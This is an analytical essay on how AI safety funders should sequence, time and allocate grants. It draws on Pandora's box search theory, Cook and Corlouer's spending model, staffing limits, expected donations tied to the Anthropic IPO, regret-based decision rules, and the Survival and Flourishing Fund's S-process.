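Take a flagship that costs 15 and has a 20% chance of paying 100, and a cheap option that costs 1 and has a 50% chance of paying 14, with costs and payoffs in the same units:

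- flagship: net value 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5, and 15 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z = 25
- cheap option: net value 0.5 × 14 − 1 = 6, and 1 = 0.5 × (14 − z), so z = 12

The flagship has the lower net value but should come first. If it succeeds, the funder never needs the cheap option and saves its cost. A funder who starts with the cheap option will go on to the flagship whatever happens, because even a prize of 14 is below 25. The expected totals are

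- flagship first: 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8
- cheap option first: 9.6

When an option yields either a fixed amount or nothing, z is its net value divided by its chance of success. So of two options with the same net value, the one less likely to succeed comes first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains more generally that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

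The advantage of choosing the right order can be very small. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop a dependable process worth 55.5 on its own or a risky one worth 19.7. Starting with the risky process is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the dependable one, so a funder who got the order wrong would lose less than 1%.

The rule also depends on assumptions that often don't hold in AI safety. It assumes that only the best result counts, which is reasonable for two designs of the same aircraft but not for a monitoring tool and a theory of how networks learn, since a company can use both. If both payoffs count in the example, the funder should buy both options, for a total of 11, and the order makes no difference. Weitzman noted that the rule can also fail if a project produces benefits while the search continues. It may then be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project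 that brings modest benefits in the meantime, and most cheap fast measures fit that description.

The rule also assumes that there is no deadline. If there is time to try only one option, the funder should choose the cheap one, because its net value is 6 and the flagship's is 5. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the loss from ignoring a deadline can be. In a version of its example, two boxes cost about 0.99 each to open, and each has a 1% chance of holding a prize of 100. Without the prize, the first box pays 1 and the second pays nothing, but the first can be opened only in the first round, while the second can wait. Weitzman's rule ranks the second box very slightly higher, so the searcher opens it first and loses the chance to open the other. Her expected net gain is about 0.01, when she could have had about 1 by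 starting with the first box.

Qin and colleagues prove that a simple alternative always achieves at least half of the best possible expected result. The searcher chooses beforehand a list of boxes she can open in time, then accepts or rejects each prize as soon as she sees it. But she knows every deadline in advance, which no AI safety funder does.

Some options become available only after others are completed. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) models a searcher who may have to open an expensive box with a poor prize to reach better ones. An organisation that must build secure offices before any AI company will share a model with it is in that position, so it would be a mistake to judge the offices only by what they achieve on their own.

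### How fast to spend a fortune

A funder can also spend nothing this year. While it waits, its money may grow and it may learn which projects are worth funding. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the most detailed public model of this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it each year among research, influence over how companies and governments develop AI, and savings.

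The user enters a forecast of when AGI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it go well, how fast savings grow and how quickly returns diminish. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. Both can lose value with age, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For each date, the program multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives then. It adds up the results and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

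Cook and Corlouer's best guesses gave these average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures are approximate, and the essay gives 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places for the bottom right-hand corner. Every rate is higher than the one Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending at, which was at most 3%. If the problem is hard, the funder should spend fastest when AGI is near and slowest when it is far away. A funder with little time has to reach the steep part of the curve now or not at all, but one with decades can let its money grow and reach that part later. For the same reason, a poorer funder should save more.

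The timing of spending mattered relatively little. The best plan was generally only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's growth and leaving the capital intact, while halving the starting capital lowered the result by 31%. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36%, which looks like a strong argument for a reserve.

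### Problems with the model

That part of the model contains an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found. The value of spending before and after the alarm depends on whether the user counts in dollars or in millions of dollars. Research progress rises with spending to the power of 0.3 in ordinary years and 0.05 after the alarm. For $100 million, the ratio of the two is

- in dollars: (10⁸)^0.3 ÷ (10⁸)^0.05 = 100
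- in millions: 100^0.3 ÷ 100^0.05 ≈ 3.2

A choice of units can't make ordinary spending thirty times more valuable, so the alarm results are unreliable. Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to undermine its numbers generally. Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after the alarm. In a later comment, he called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not calculated corrected results. He guessed that funders should donate more aggressively.

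Trammell's other objection is harder to fix. The model treats all funders as one, but a real foundation controls only part of the money and has to consider what the others will do. Suppose that the field has $4 billion and ought to spend 12% of it, or $480 million, this year. A foundation with $400 million should base its spending on what the other funders spend, not just spend 12% of its own money. It should hold back if they are already spending $600 million, and spend everything it has if they are spending only $80 million. The others may change their plans in response, and the calculation soon becomes very difficult. Trammell accepted that treating all funders as one might be close enough to the truth for AI safety. That was more plausible when the field had hardly any large donors besides Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation.

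Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out the risk of a collapse in savings, which it assumes will grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held over half of the wealth from which they estimated the field's capital. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after their essay appeared on 24 October 2022. A fall in AI shares could do similar damage to the field's savings today.

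The direction of the main finding still seems right for 2026. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, a median of 2030 was eight years away, and several current forecasts are shorter than eight years. But their comparison with actual spending is out of date. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

### What waiting costs an organisation

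Coefficient Giving argues that organisations can do more with money today than with the same money in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and make plans. The model largely leaves this out. If a research group can at most double its staff each year and still work well, a group of ten that is funded now could have 40 people in two years. If the donor waits two years, the group will still have only ten people when the money arrives, however large the grant. *We need unhobbled donors* makes the same point about credibility, because policymakers and journalists take years to trust a new organisation. It concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

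Even without these growing pains, waiting is expensive when the deadline is near. Suppose that savings grow by 8.5% a year and the deadline arrives at a yearly rate of 20%. After two years a donor has 18% more money, but any programme it starts is only 67% as likely to finish in time as one that started at the beginning:

- 1.18 × 0.67 ≈ 0.79

If every extra dollar is as useful as the first, the donor has lost about a fifth of the value. The two effects balance at a yearly rate of about 8%, or a median wait of eight and a half years. If savings grew by 20% a year, that median wait would fall to just under four years, but few donors can count on such growth.

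Waiting can also bring valuable knowledge, as it did before ARIA cancelled its £18 million award. However, waiting two years reveals little about a research programme that nobody has begun. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that a donor who waits a couple of years will probably know which approach was right, but will have lost most of their leverage and the time that the best projects need. If donations rise as sharply as many in the field expect, a dollar held until then will also achieve less, because other donors will already have funded the best remaining projects.

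A pilot avoids much of this loss, because a team starts hiring and learning while most of the money stays in the bank. But the terms have to attract people, so a pilot that depends on senior staff may have to guarantee them two or three years' pay even if the full programme never goes ahead.

If a funder wants a reserve, it makes sense to keep it for work that existing teams could begin within weeks, such as fixing a newly discovered fault. The money for a slow programme's first stage is the worst source for it, because a year lost there can't be recovered.

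## What changes when money grows faster than staff?

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building are on course to grow from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A foundation can increase its budget sixfold in two years more easily than it can find six times as many people who can judge proposals well.

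The foundation has changed its procedures so that each employee can move more money. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from this year, including Resolution's. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Those changes let it decide on Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. Grantmakers also encourage strong organisations to ask for more, including larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries. Last year Claire Zabel started a team that works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other teams plan for a range of timelines. Staff time is still the foundation's main limit.

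### Two limits at once

In the earlier examples, money was the funder's only scarce resource. Suppose that it also has just 1,000 staff days a year for investigating grants, and that it can make two kinds:

| | Staff days | Cost | Good done | Good per $1 million | Good per staff day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant | 4 | $0.25 million | 1 unit | 4 units | 0.25 units |
| Large grant | 60 | $40 million | 60 units | 1.5 units | 1 unit |

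Small grants do more good per dollar, and large grants do more good per day. With $100 million, the funder could make

- 250 small grants: 1,000 days, $62.5 million, 250 units
- one large grant and 235 small ones: 1,000 days, $98.75 million, 295 units

The first plan uses all the staff time but leaves $37.5 million unspent. Replacing 15 small grants with one large one takes the same 60 days and does 45 more units of good. A second large grant would leave only $20 million for small ones and lower the total to 200 units.

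With $300 million, the best mix is six large grants and 160 small ones, for 520 units. The large grants still do less than half as much good per dollar as the small ones. An outsider who looked only at cost-effectiveness would mistake the effect of a larger budget for lower standards.

Staff become more valuable as the budget grows. At $300 million, one more employee working 200 days a year could make 50 more small grants from the $20 million left over, raising the total to 570 units. To reach 570 with its original staff, the funder would need another $42.5 million. Above about $643 million, extra money achieves nothing without more staff, because 16 large grants and 10 small ones take up all of the original staff's time.

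Speeding up procedures has much the same effect as hiring. If a small grant took two days instead of four, the funder could make five large grants and 350 small ones, worth 650 units in total. That total would still be higher than with four-day grants even if lighter checks made the average small grant a third less valuable. This gives some support to Coefficient Giving's single extra sign-off, although the example leaves out grants that do harm.

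The example also assumes there is always another good grant to make. The funder may be limited by *absorptive capacity*, the amount of money a field or organisation can use well in a given time. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held the foundation back. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

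The supply of projects seems to have improved since then. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes evaluating applicants in three rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, and he did not have time to investigate every promising one seriously.

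### How much money may arrive

The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion for this year is the largest pledge with a date. Its earlier $25 billion commitment has no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year. Even the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads, covers young users' safety and preparation for biological threats as well as model safety, Observer reports.

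Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion, using Forbes' estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. In November, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion. The increase is almost entirely due to the company's valuation:

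- March: 7 × 1.8% × $380 billion × 80% ≈ $38 billion
- November: 7 × 1.8% × $1.1 trillion × 80% ≈ $111 billion

Employees and the company have promised more. About half the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and says all these commitments together come to roughly 20% of its shares (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, 20% would be about $220 billion. TechCrunch's estimate is about $156 billion (repeated in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*).

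Both figures describe possible future donations, and the founders can revoke their pledges. When Anthropic announced the fund, it still needed its stockholders' approval and gave no timetable for spending, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. Anthropic mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to people as possible uses, and gave AI's effect on jobs as its example.

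Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an offer price of $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* gives a price of $82.78 by 24 November. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares, and the founders up to a year, with some exceptions. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters. Much of the staff's money should therefore become available around May 2027, and the founders' by November 2027, which gives funders between six months and a year to prepare.

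Estimates of the yearly flow of philanthropic money to all causes are similar. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated at least $37 billion, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projects $40 billion. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, uses $50 billion and calls it fairly conservative. If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

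Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, doubted that so much money would arrive, because few people who promise to give away a fortune follow through. He offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Another reader pointed out that Daniela Amodei had recently confirmed the pledge publicly, but Abramovitch dismissed her statement as ordinary public relations.

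Even willing donors find it hard to give quickly. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had about $21 billion left in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation. They therefore gave away about 3% of the money, and an investment return above that rate would leave them richer than before.

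### Funders built for speed

Several smaller funders try to save time for applicants, evaluators or both. Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, lets individuals called regrantors hand out donors' money on their own judgement. Its new Falcon Fund promises grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431*, the fund focuses on animal welfare, particularly how transformative AI will affect animals.

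Another platform, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round in the summer for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* gives a range of $5,000 to $50,000 per grant, which means between 20 and 200 grants. At four staff days per grant, distributing the money would take 80 to 800 staff days. Coefficient Giving commits the same amount in about nine hours at this year's rate. The platform reduces the work by letting people share their evaluations in a public database, so several donors can use the same ones.

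Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched this year, lets donors share evaluators. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), applicants answer four questions, and each evaluator then draws a curve for every organisation, showing how much the next dollar would be worth there at each level of funding. The evaluators take turns giving money to whichever organisation is highest on their own curves, which is a practical version of the equal-value rule. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they allocate and the platform takes 3%, so a first round of about $20 million would cost roughly $1 million to run.

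The process takes about two months from the deadline to the recommendations, although urgent projects can get money sooner. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sets a similar limit of eight weeks for a $10 million programme on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The programme's first application should take under an hour. Like Fast Grants, these schemes suit existing teams better than new flagship programmes.

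### Where the extra money could go

The Counterfactual, a newsletter, argues for putting billions of dollars into media and politics now, because film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already employ people who can spend large sums quickly. It says that AI safety research can't absorb as much because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, whereas a single election campaign, Barack Obama's in 2012, spent $1.1 billion. It also says that public support for AI rules is wide but weak. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

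Being able to spend money doesn't mean being able to use it well. The essay describes a documentary about AI that had an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews but sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in America. The newsletter attributes this to how the film was distributed, since *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. That may be right, but the documentary shows that a well-made campaign can easily fail to reach the public.

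Political work may also need less than billions of dollars. The essay counts $105 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025, $125 million in a political fund that it links to OpenAI, and $65 million that Meta is spending on state elections. The total, $295 million, is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Safety advocates probably spend far too little, since one of their main lobbying groups spent $310,000 in 2025. But they could match the industry's total and still have most of the new money left.

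Spending beyond that could backfire. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that money that flows too narrowly and visibly mobilises opponents and invites suspicion. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, which use similar tactics, and he wants donors to build a wider range of them before the money arrives. Some of the money can't go into politics. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political contributions from its fund's shares, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* notes that candidates and some partisan groups can't take certain kinds of institutional money.

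More grantmakers would help funders make better use of new money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. The Counterfactual reports that Coefficient Giving's technical team moved $140 million last year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 30 to 60 people could move $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year. That is enough for today's budgets but could fall well short if large donations arrive from Anthropic.

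The Counterfactual quotes Hazell, of Coefficient Giving, as saying that his team tripled its staff and grants within a year while doing about as much good per dollar. If Hazell is right, the returns to hiring had not started to diminish. Bentham's Bulldog quotes his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Muehlhauser says that when a good candidate turns the job down, the money is usually delayed another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that limited capacity could delay much of the new money for years.

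Hazell and Muehlhauser want to recruit people, and 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving, so none of them is neutral. Still, the two-limit example suggests why they could be right. The main drawback of hiring is that good candidates are usually already doing other valuable work. Funders also gain nothing overall when they hire from each other, as when the OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its life sciences work.

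Bentham's Bulldog wants people to found new organisations, including some that help others get started. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited founders to propose ambitious AI safety initiatives. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. Tsimerman's institute wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027.

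Readers of Bentham's Bulldog replied that an organisation can hardly prepare to spend money it doesn't have, and that new groups can rarely use millions well in their first two years. To see how much growth matters, suppose that a team of ten costs $4 million a year and can double annually. Over three years it spends

- 4 + 8 + 16 = $28 million

so a $40 million grant on the first day would leave $12 million idle. Ten such teams, however, could between them spend $160 million in the third year. Seeding many teams now creates absorptive capacity for money that arrives in 2028, which is part of Coefficient Giving's reason for expanding early.

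A funder can also keep a high bar and spend more slowly. Coefficient Giving expects to go on rejecting many proposals, even good ones, and says it puts impact before the amount of money it moves. In the earlier example, replacing 15 small grants with one large one adds 45 units for an extra $36.25 million, or about 1.24 units per million. At a yearly deadline rate of 20%, the money has an 82% chance of still being useful next year. Ignoring investment returns, the funder should hold back the extra $36.25 million if next year's grants would add more than 1.24 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.5 units per million.

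A funder that can hire enough people within the year, and find enough good projects, should wait, because it could then put the money into small grants at 4 units per million. If it can't hire, it should make the large grant now, because it will face the same shortage next year with less time left. A high bar is therefore much easier to defend when the funder is also recruiting, as Coefficient Giving is.

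### Risks of fast growth

New donors are easy to mislead. Habryka warns that applicants have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, that information about them is scattered, and that it is often hard to tell how much more money they could use. Many donors respond by asking relatives or old friends to manage their giving. An experienced evaluator may catch a weak proposal in a few days, but evaluators have less time for each proposal when money grows faster than staff.

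The remaining opportunities also get more expensive as donors fund the best ones. In global health, the cost of saving one more child's life may rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. Berger considers this good news because it would mean donors had already funded the cheaper ways to save lives. AI safety has no comparable estimate of what a given benefit costs, so a funder could pay three times as much for the same benefit without noticing.

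The new donors' ties to AI companies create another problem, because some of the nonprofits that need money evaluate those companies. Transformer reports a worry that donors will avoid groups that threaten their employers. METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. Several other safety groups had no published policy on donations from AI company staff when Transformer asked in March. A larger budget can't restore an evaluator's lost reputation for independence, so an evaluator may do better to stay small.

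Organisations that use AI wealth to grow also depend on AI share prices. Anthropic's shares lost about a quarter of their value between the opening trade and 24 November. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and said their own guess would be higher if anything.

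If a group has 20 staff on older grants and hires 40 more with donations from AI employees, an 80% fall in those donations would force it to cut 32 posts, more than half of its staff. The collapse of FTX did more damage than that, because creditors could reclaim some of the money its foundation had already paid out. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that this would not happen to donations from shares that employees had earned legitimately. The main risk is therefore to future grants, and donors can reduce it by selling shares when the restrictions on selling end and paying for several years in advance.

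One person who replied to Chen thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in that world. If AI progress had slowed, quick measures would be less urgent, but flagship programmes would have more time to finish just as their funding disappeared. Flagship programmes therefore benefit most from being paid in advance.

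## Which decision rules help when the probabilities are disputed?

A foundation with enough money and enough grantmakers can still get stuck because its staff disagree about the odds. In the running example, suppose they accept every figure except the chance that the $80 million flagship programme will finish before the deadline. With a budget of $100 million, the expected risk points removed are

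| | Enough time | Not enough time |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship with $20 million of cheap measures | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| Cheap measures only | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The 2.80 already allows for the 80% chance that the flagship fails even with enough time.

### Three rules for the same choice

Someone who maximises expected value takes the flagship package if the chance of finishing in time is above 36%. This rule requires a probability, but often not a precise one. Suppose the flagship takes four years, and some staff forecast a median of one year until the deadline while others forecast Ord's 12. If the deadline arrives at a constant yearly rate, the chance of finishing in time is 6% on the first forecast and 79% on the second. Weighting the two equally gives 43%, which favours the flagship. The choice changes only if the one-year forecast deserves more than about 59% of the weight, so the staff can debate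 that weight instead of the date.

The weakness of expected value is that its formula treats a guess the same as a measurement. If the flagship's chance of success were 10% instead of 20%, the threshold would rise from 36% to 72%. The 43% average would then fall below the threshold, which would favour cheap measures.

A cautious funder might instead choose the option whose worst result is best. This rule needs no probabilities, and it favours cheap measures, which remove 1.52 points whatever happens, over the flagship package, which could remove only 0.80. It makes sense in computer security, where the worst case is likely because an attacker will look for the weakest point. That reason doesn't apply to a deadline, which no attacker chooses. The rule would reject the flagship package even if it had a 99% chance of finishing in time and thereby removing all the risk. It also gives no guidance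 if the cases considered include one in which nothing works, such as a deadline next week, because every option then has the same worst result.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a third rule, which is to minimise the largest *regret*. Regret here means the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same case:

- flagship package: no regret if there is enough time, 1.52 − 0.80 = 0.72 if there isn't
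- cheap measures only: 2.80 − 1.52 = 1.28 if there is enough time, no regret if there isn't

Minimising the largest regret favours the flagship package, because its largest regret is smaller. With two options and two cases, this rule always gives the same answer as treating the cases as equally likely. A funder who follows it would therefore pick the flagship even if they thought the chance of finishing in time was only 10%, and would expect to remove 1.00 points instead of the 1.52 expected from the other package.

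The answer can also depend on how the funder divides up the cases. If the funder lists the research's success and failure separately, the largest regret from choosing cheap measures rises from 1.28 to 9.28, because the flagship package removes 10.80 points if the research succeeds in time. The flagship's largest regret is still 0.72, so the rule would favour it even if its chance of success were one in a million.

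Adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. A hypothetical emergency programme would spend the whole $100 million helping governments and companies shut down dangerous AI systems. It would remove 2.20 points if the deadline is near, but only 1.00 if there is enough time, because its methods go out of date.

| | Enough time | Not enough time | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
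|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship package | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Cheap measures only | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Emergency programme | 1.00 | 2.20 | – | 1.80 |

Adding the emergency programme gives cheap measures the smallest maximum regret, although neither they nor the flagship have changed and the funder won't fund the emergency programme. No probability would justify choosing cheap measures, because the emergency programme has the highest expected value if the chance of enough time is below 44%, and the flagship has the highest if it is above. A grantmaker who understood the rule could change a decision by adding a proposal that nobody meant to fund.

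### Ord's objection to regret

Toby Ord thinks people let regret, in an informal sense, influence them too much. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he imagines working on a book for three and a half years, then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel he had wasted his time. He suspects that fear of feeling like a "chump" puts people off slow projects that are worth doing, and he would rather they compared expected values.

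On his timelines, a five-year project loses only a fifth of its value. He thinks it isn't unusual for someone's slow project to have ten times the impact of their quick ones, so it would still be eight times as good after that loss. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that even a 50% loss is small compared with the differences between projects.

Ord also accepted Ryan Greenblatt's point that this loss isn't the only consideration, because work aimed at an early deadline has extra leverage. Even with that leverage, the slow project can still have the higher expected value. If quick work achieved three times as much when AI came early, its expected value would rise from 1 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units, but the slow project's 8 units would still be almost six times as much.

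*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" among 14 common mistakes. Ord is right that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding by the fear of feeling foolish, but his wording also covers Savage's rule, which textbooks do teach. That rule counts the regret of having done too little as well as the regret of having wasted effort. In the running example it favours the slow programme, the opposite of what Ord complains about.

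People worry more about finishing too late than about missing an opportunity because a half-finished book is easier to picture. Ord says governments might one day be willing to delay superintelligence by treaty, only to find that nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork. They might also refuse a delay because no team, such as the one led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had developed a safer way to get the technology's benefits. He suggests listing what people would wish someone had started if it turned out that they had 10 or 15 years. That seems useful for any funder whose staff worry mainly about finishing too late.

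### A share of the budget for each worldview

The three rules assume that colleagues agree on what counts as a good result. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faced a deeper disagreement. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs involve a mix of facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty.

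He compared a charity that prevents the loss of a year of human life for about $100 with campaigns that free over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of human life should then consider the campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity, while someone who thinks hens don't matter morally should consider the campaigns worthless. Further study of the campaigns can't settle how much a hen's life matters.

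Karnofsky's answer was to put substantial resources behind each worldview that the foundation found highly plausible. Part of his case rests on diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and that one standard budget does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. A funder with ten such budgets gets

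- all ten on the best worldview: 5 × 2 = 10 units
- one on each worldview: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units

The even split stops being better if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky likewise limited the argument to worldviews of roughly similar expected value.

He also considered people whose values are too different to compare. If they had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, they would probably want the rich person to support everyone's priorities to some extent. On his figures, a rich person who spread the money this way would achieve about half as much by their own standards, and the others would be far better off.

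Dividing the budget between groups of staff who disagree lets each group fund a programme that the others would have voted against, but only if the programme costs no more than that group's share. Suppose a foundation divides $100 million equally between staff who expect an early deadline and staff who expect a late one. The second group has $50 million and can't fund an $80 million flagship. If the foundation divides $200 million instead, the second group can fund the flagship even if the first group opposes it.

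Karnofsky did not propose equal shares and said he had no detailed method for setting the shares. In practice, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns fell sharply or another use of the money was clearly better. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) went further and proposed separate "buckets" of money, sized by how credible each worldview was, how much was at stake under it and what a fair agreement between the worldviews might be. Karnofsky recommended diversification for large funders, not for someone giving $100,000 a year.

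There is little evidence on whether spreading funding across very different causes improves results. Karnofsky hoped, among other things, that a funder backing ten such causes would eventually learn something about its own judgement, because some of them ought to succeed. That might take a long time. Even if the funder's judgement is sound, ten independent bets with a 10% chance of success each will all fail about 35% of the time.

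### Combining the judges' curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its judges' opinions through what it calls the S-process, short for "simulation". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, and Habryka's Lightcone Commons now works in a similar way. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, funders choose six "recommenders" for each round, who read the applications and meet several times. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* describes the curves they use. In outline:

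1. Each recommender draws a curve of marginal value for every organisation.
2. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it wants to defer to each one.
3. A computer program uses both sets of curves to simulate how the money would be divided.
4. The recommenders discuss the result and adjust their curves, and the program runs again.
5. The funders make final changes and decide what to pay.

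Suppose that there are two recommenders, whom the funder trusts equally, and $6 million to give away. They value each successive million as follows:

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 10, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Training course | 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 5 |

In a simplified version of the simulation, they take turns as Lightcone Commons' evaluators do, giving $1 million at a time and counting what the other has already given:

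- A gives to the monitoring tool (10), then B to the theory group (9)
- A gives to the monitoring tool again (7), then B to the theory group again (8)
- A switches to the training course (6), because a third million for the tool is worth only 3, and B stays with the theory group (7).

The theory group gets $3 million, the monitoring tool $2 million and the training course $1 million. If the funder had averaged the two sets of curves instead, the theory group would have received $2 million, the tool $1 million and the course $3 million.

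This difference is deliberate. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender likes. One expert can therefore fund a theory that the others think hopeless. But in this example both recommenders would have preferred averaging, which is worth 27 units instead of 23 by A's curves and 34 instead of 30 by B's. Each spent money on a favourite that the other thought worthless, and neither allowed for the benefit that the other would get from the training course. They could notice this in the discussions and change their curves, but the simplified simulation doesn't correct it.

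The S-process suits large programmes poorly. It moves money in small steps, so, like the equal-value rule, it never starts funding an all-or-nothing flagship. The fund's size is also an obstacle. A copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki gives a total of $35 million for 2025, less than half the flagship's price, and about $152 million since 2019. The S-process works better for organisations that can use a little more money each year, including unpopular ones.

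The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also divided its recommenders by outlook, much as Karnofsky divided money. In 2024 it used twelve, in three tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the S-process with a simpler method. The fund could make one fairly cheaply if it has kept its old curves. It could work out which grants averaging would have produced, then ask outside judges to assess the organisations whose grants differ between the two methods.

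### Giving individuals their own budgets

A funder can also avoid combining judgements. Good Ventures' *Projects, People and Processes* describes Karnofsky's distinction between delegating by project, by person and by process. The S-process delegates by process, while regranting, which Manifund uses, delegates by person.

The main advantage of regranting is that an unusual project needs only one supporter. If ten regrantors each have an independent 20% chance of recognising a good but strange idea, at least one will recognise it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A committee of the same ten people that needs six votes will approve it less than 1% of the time.

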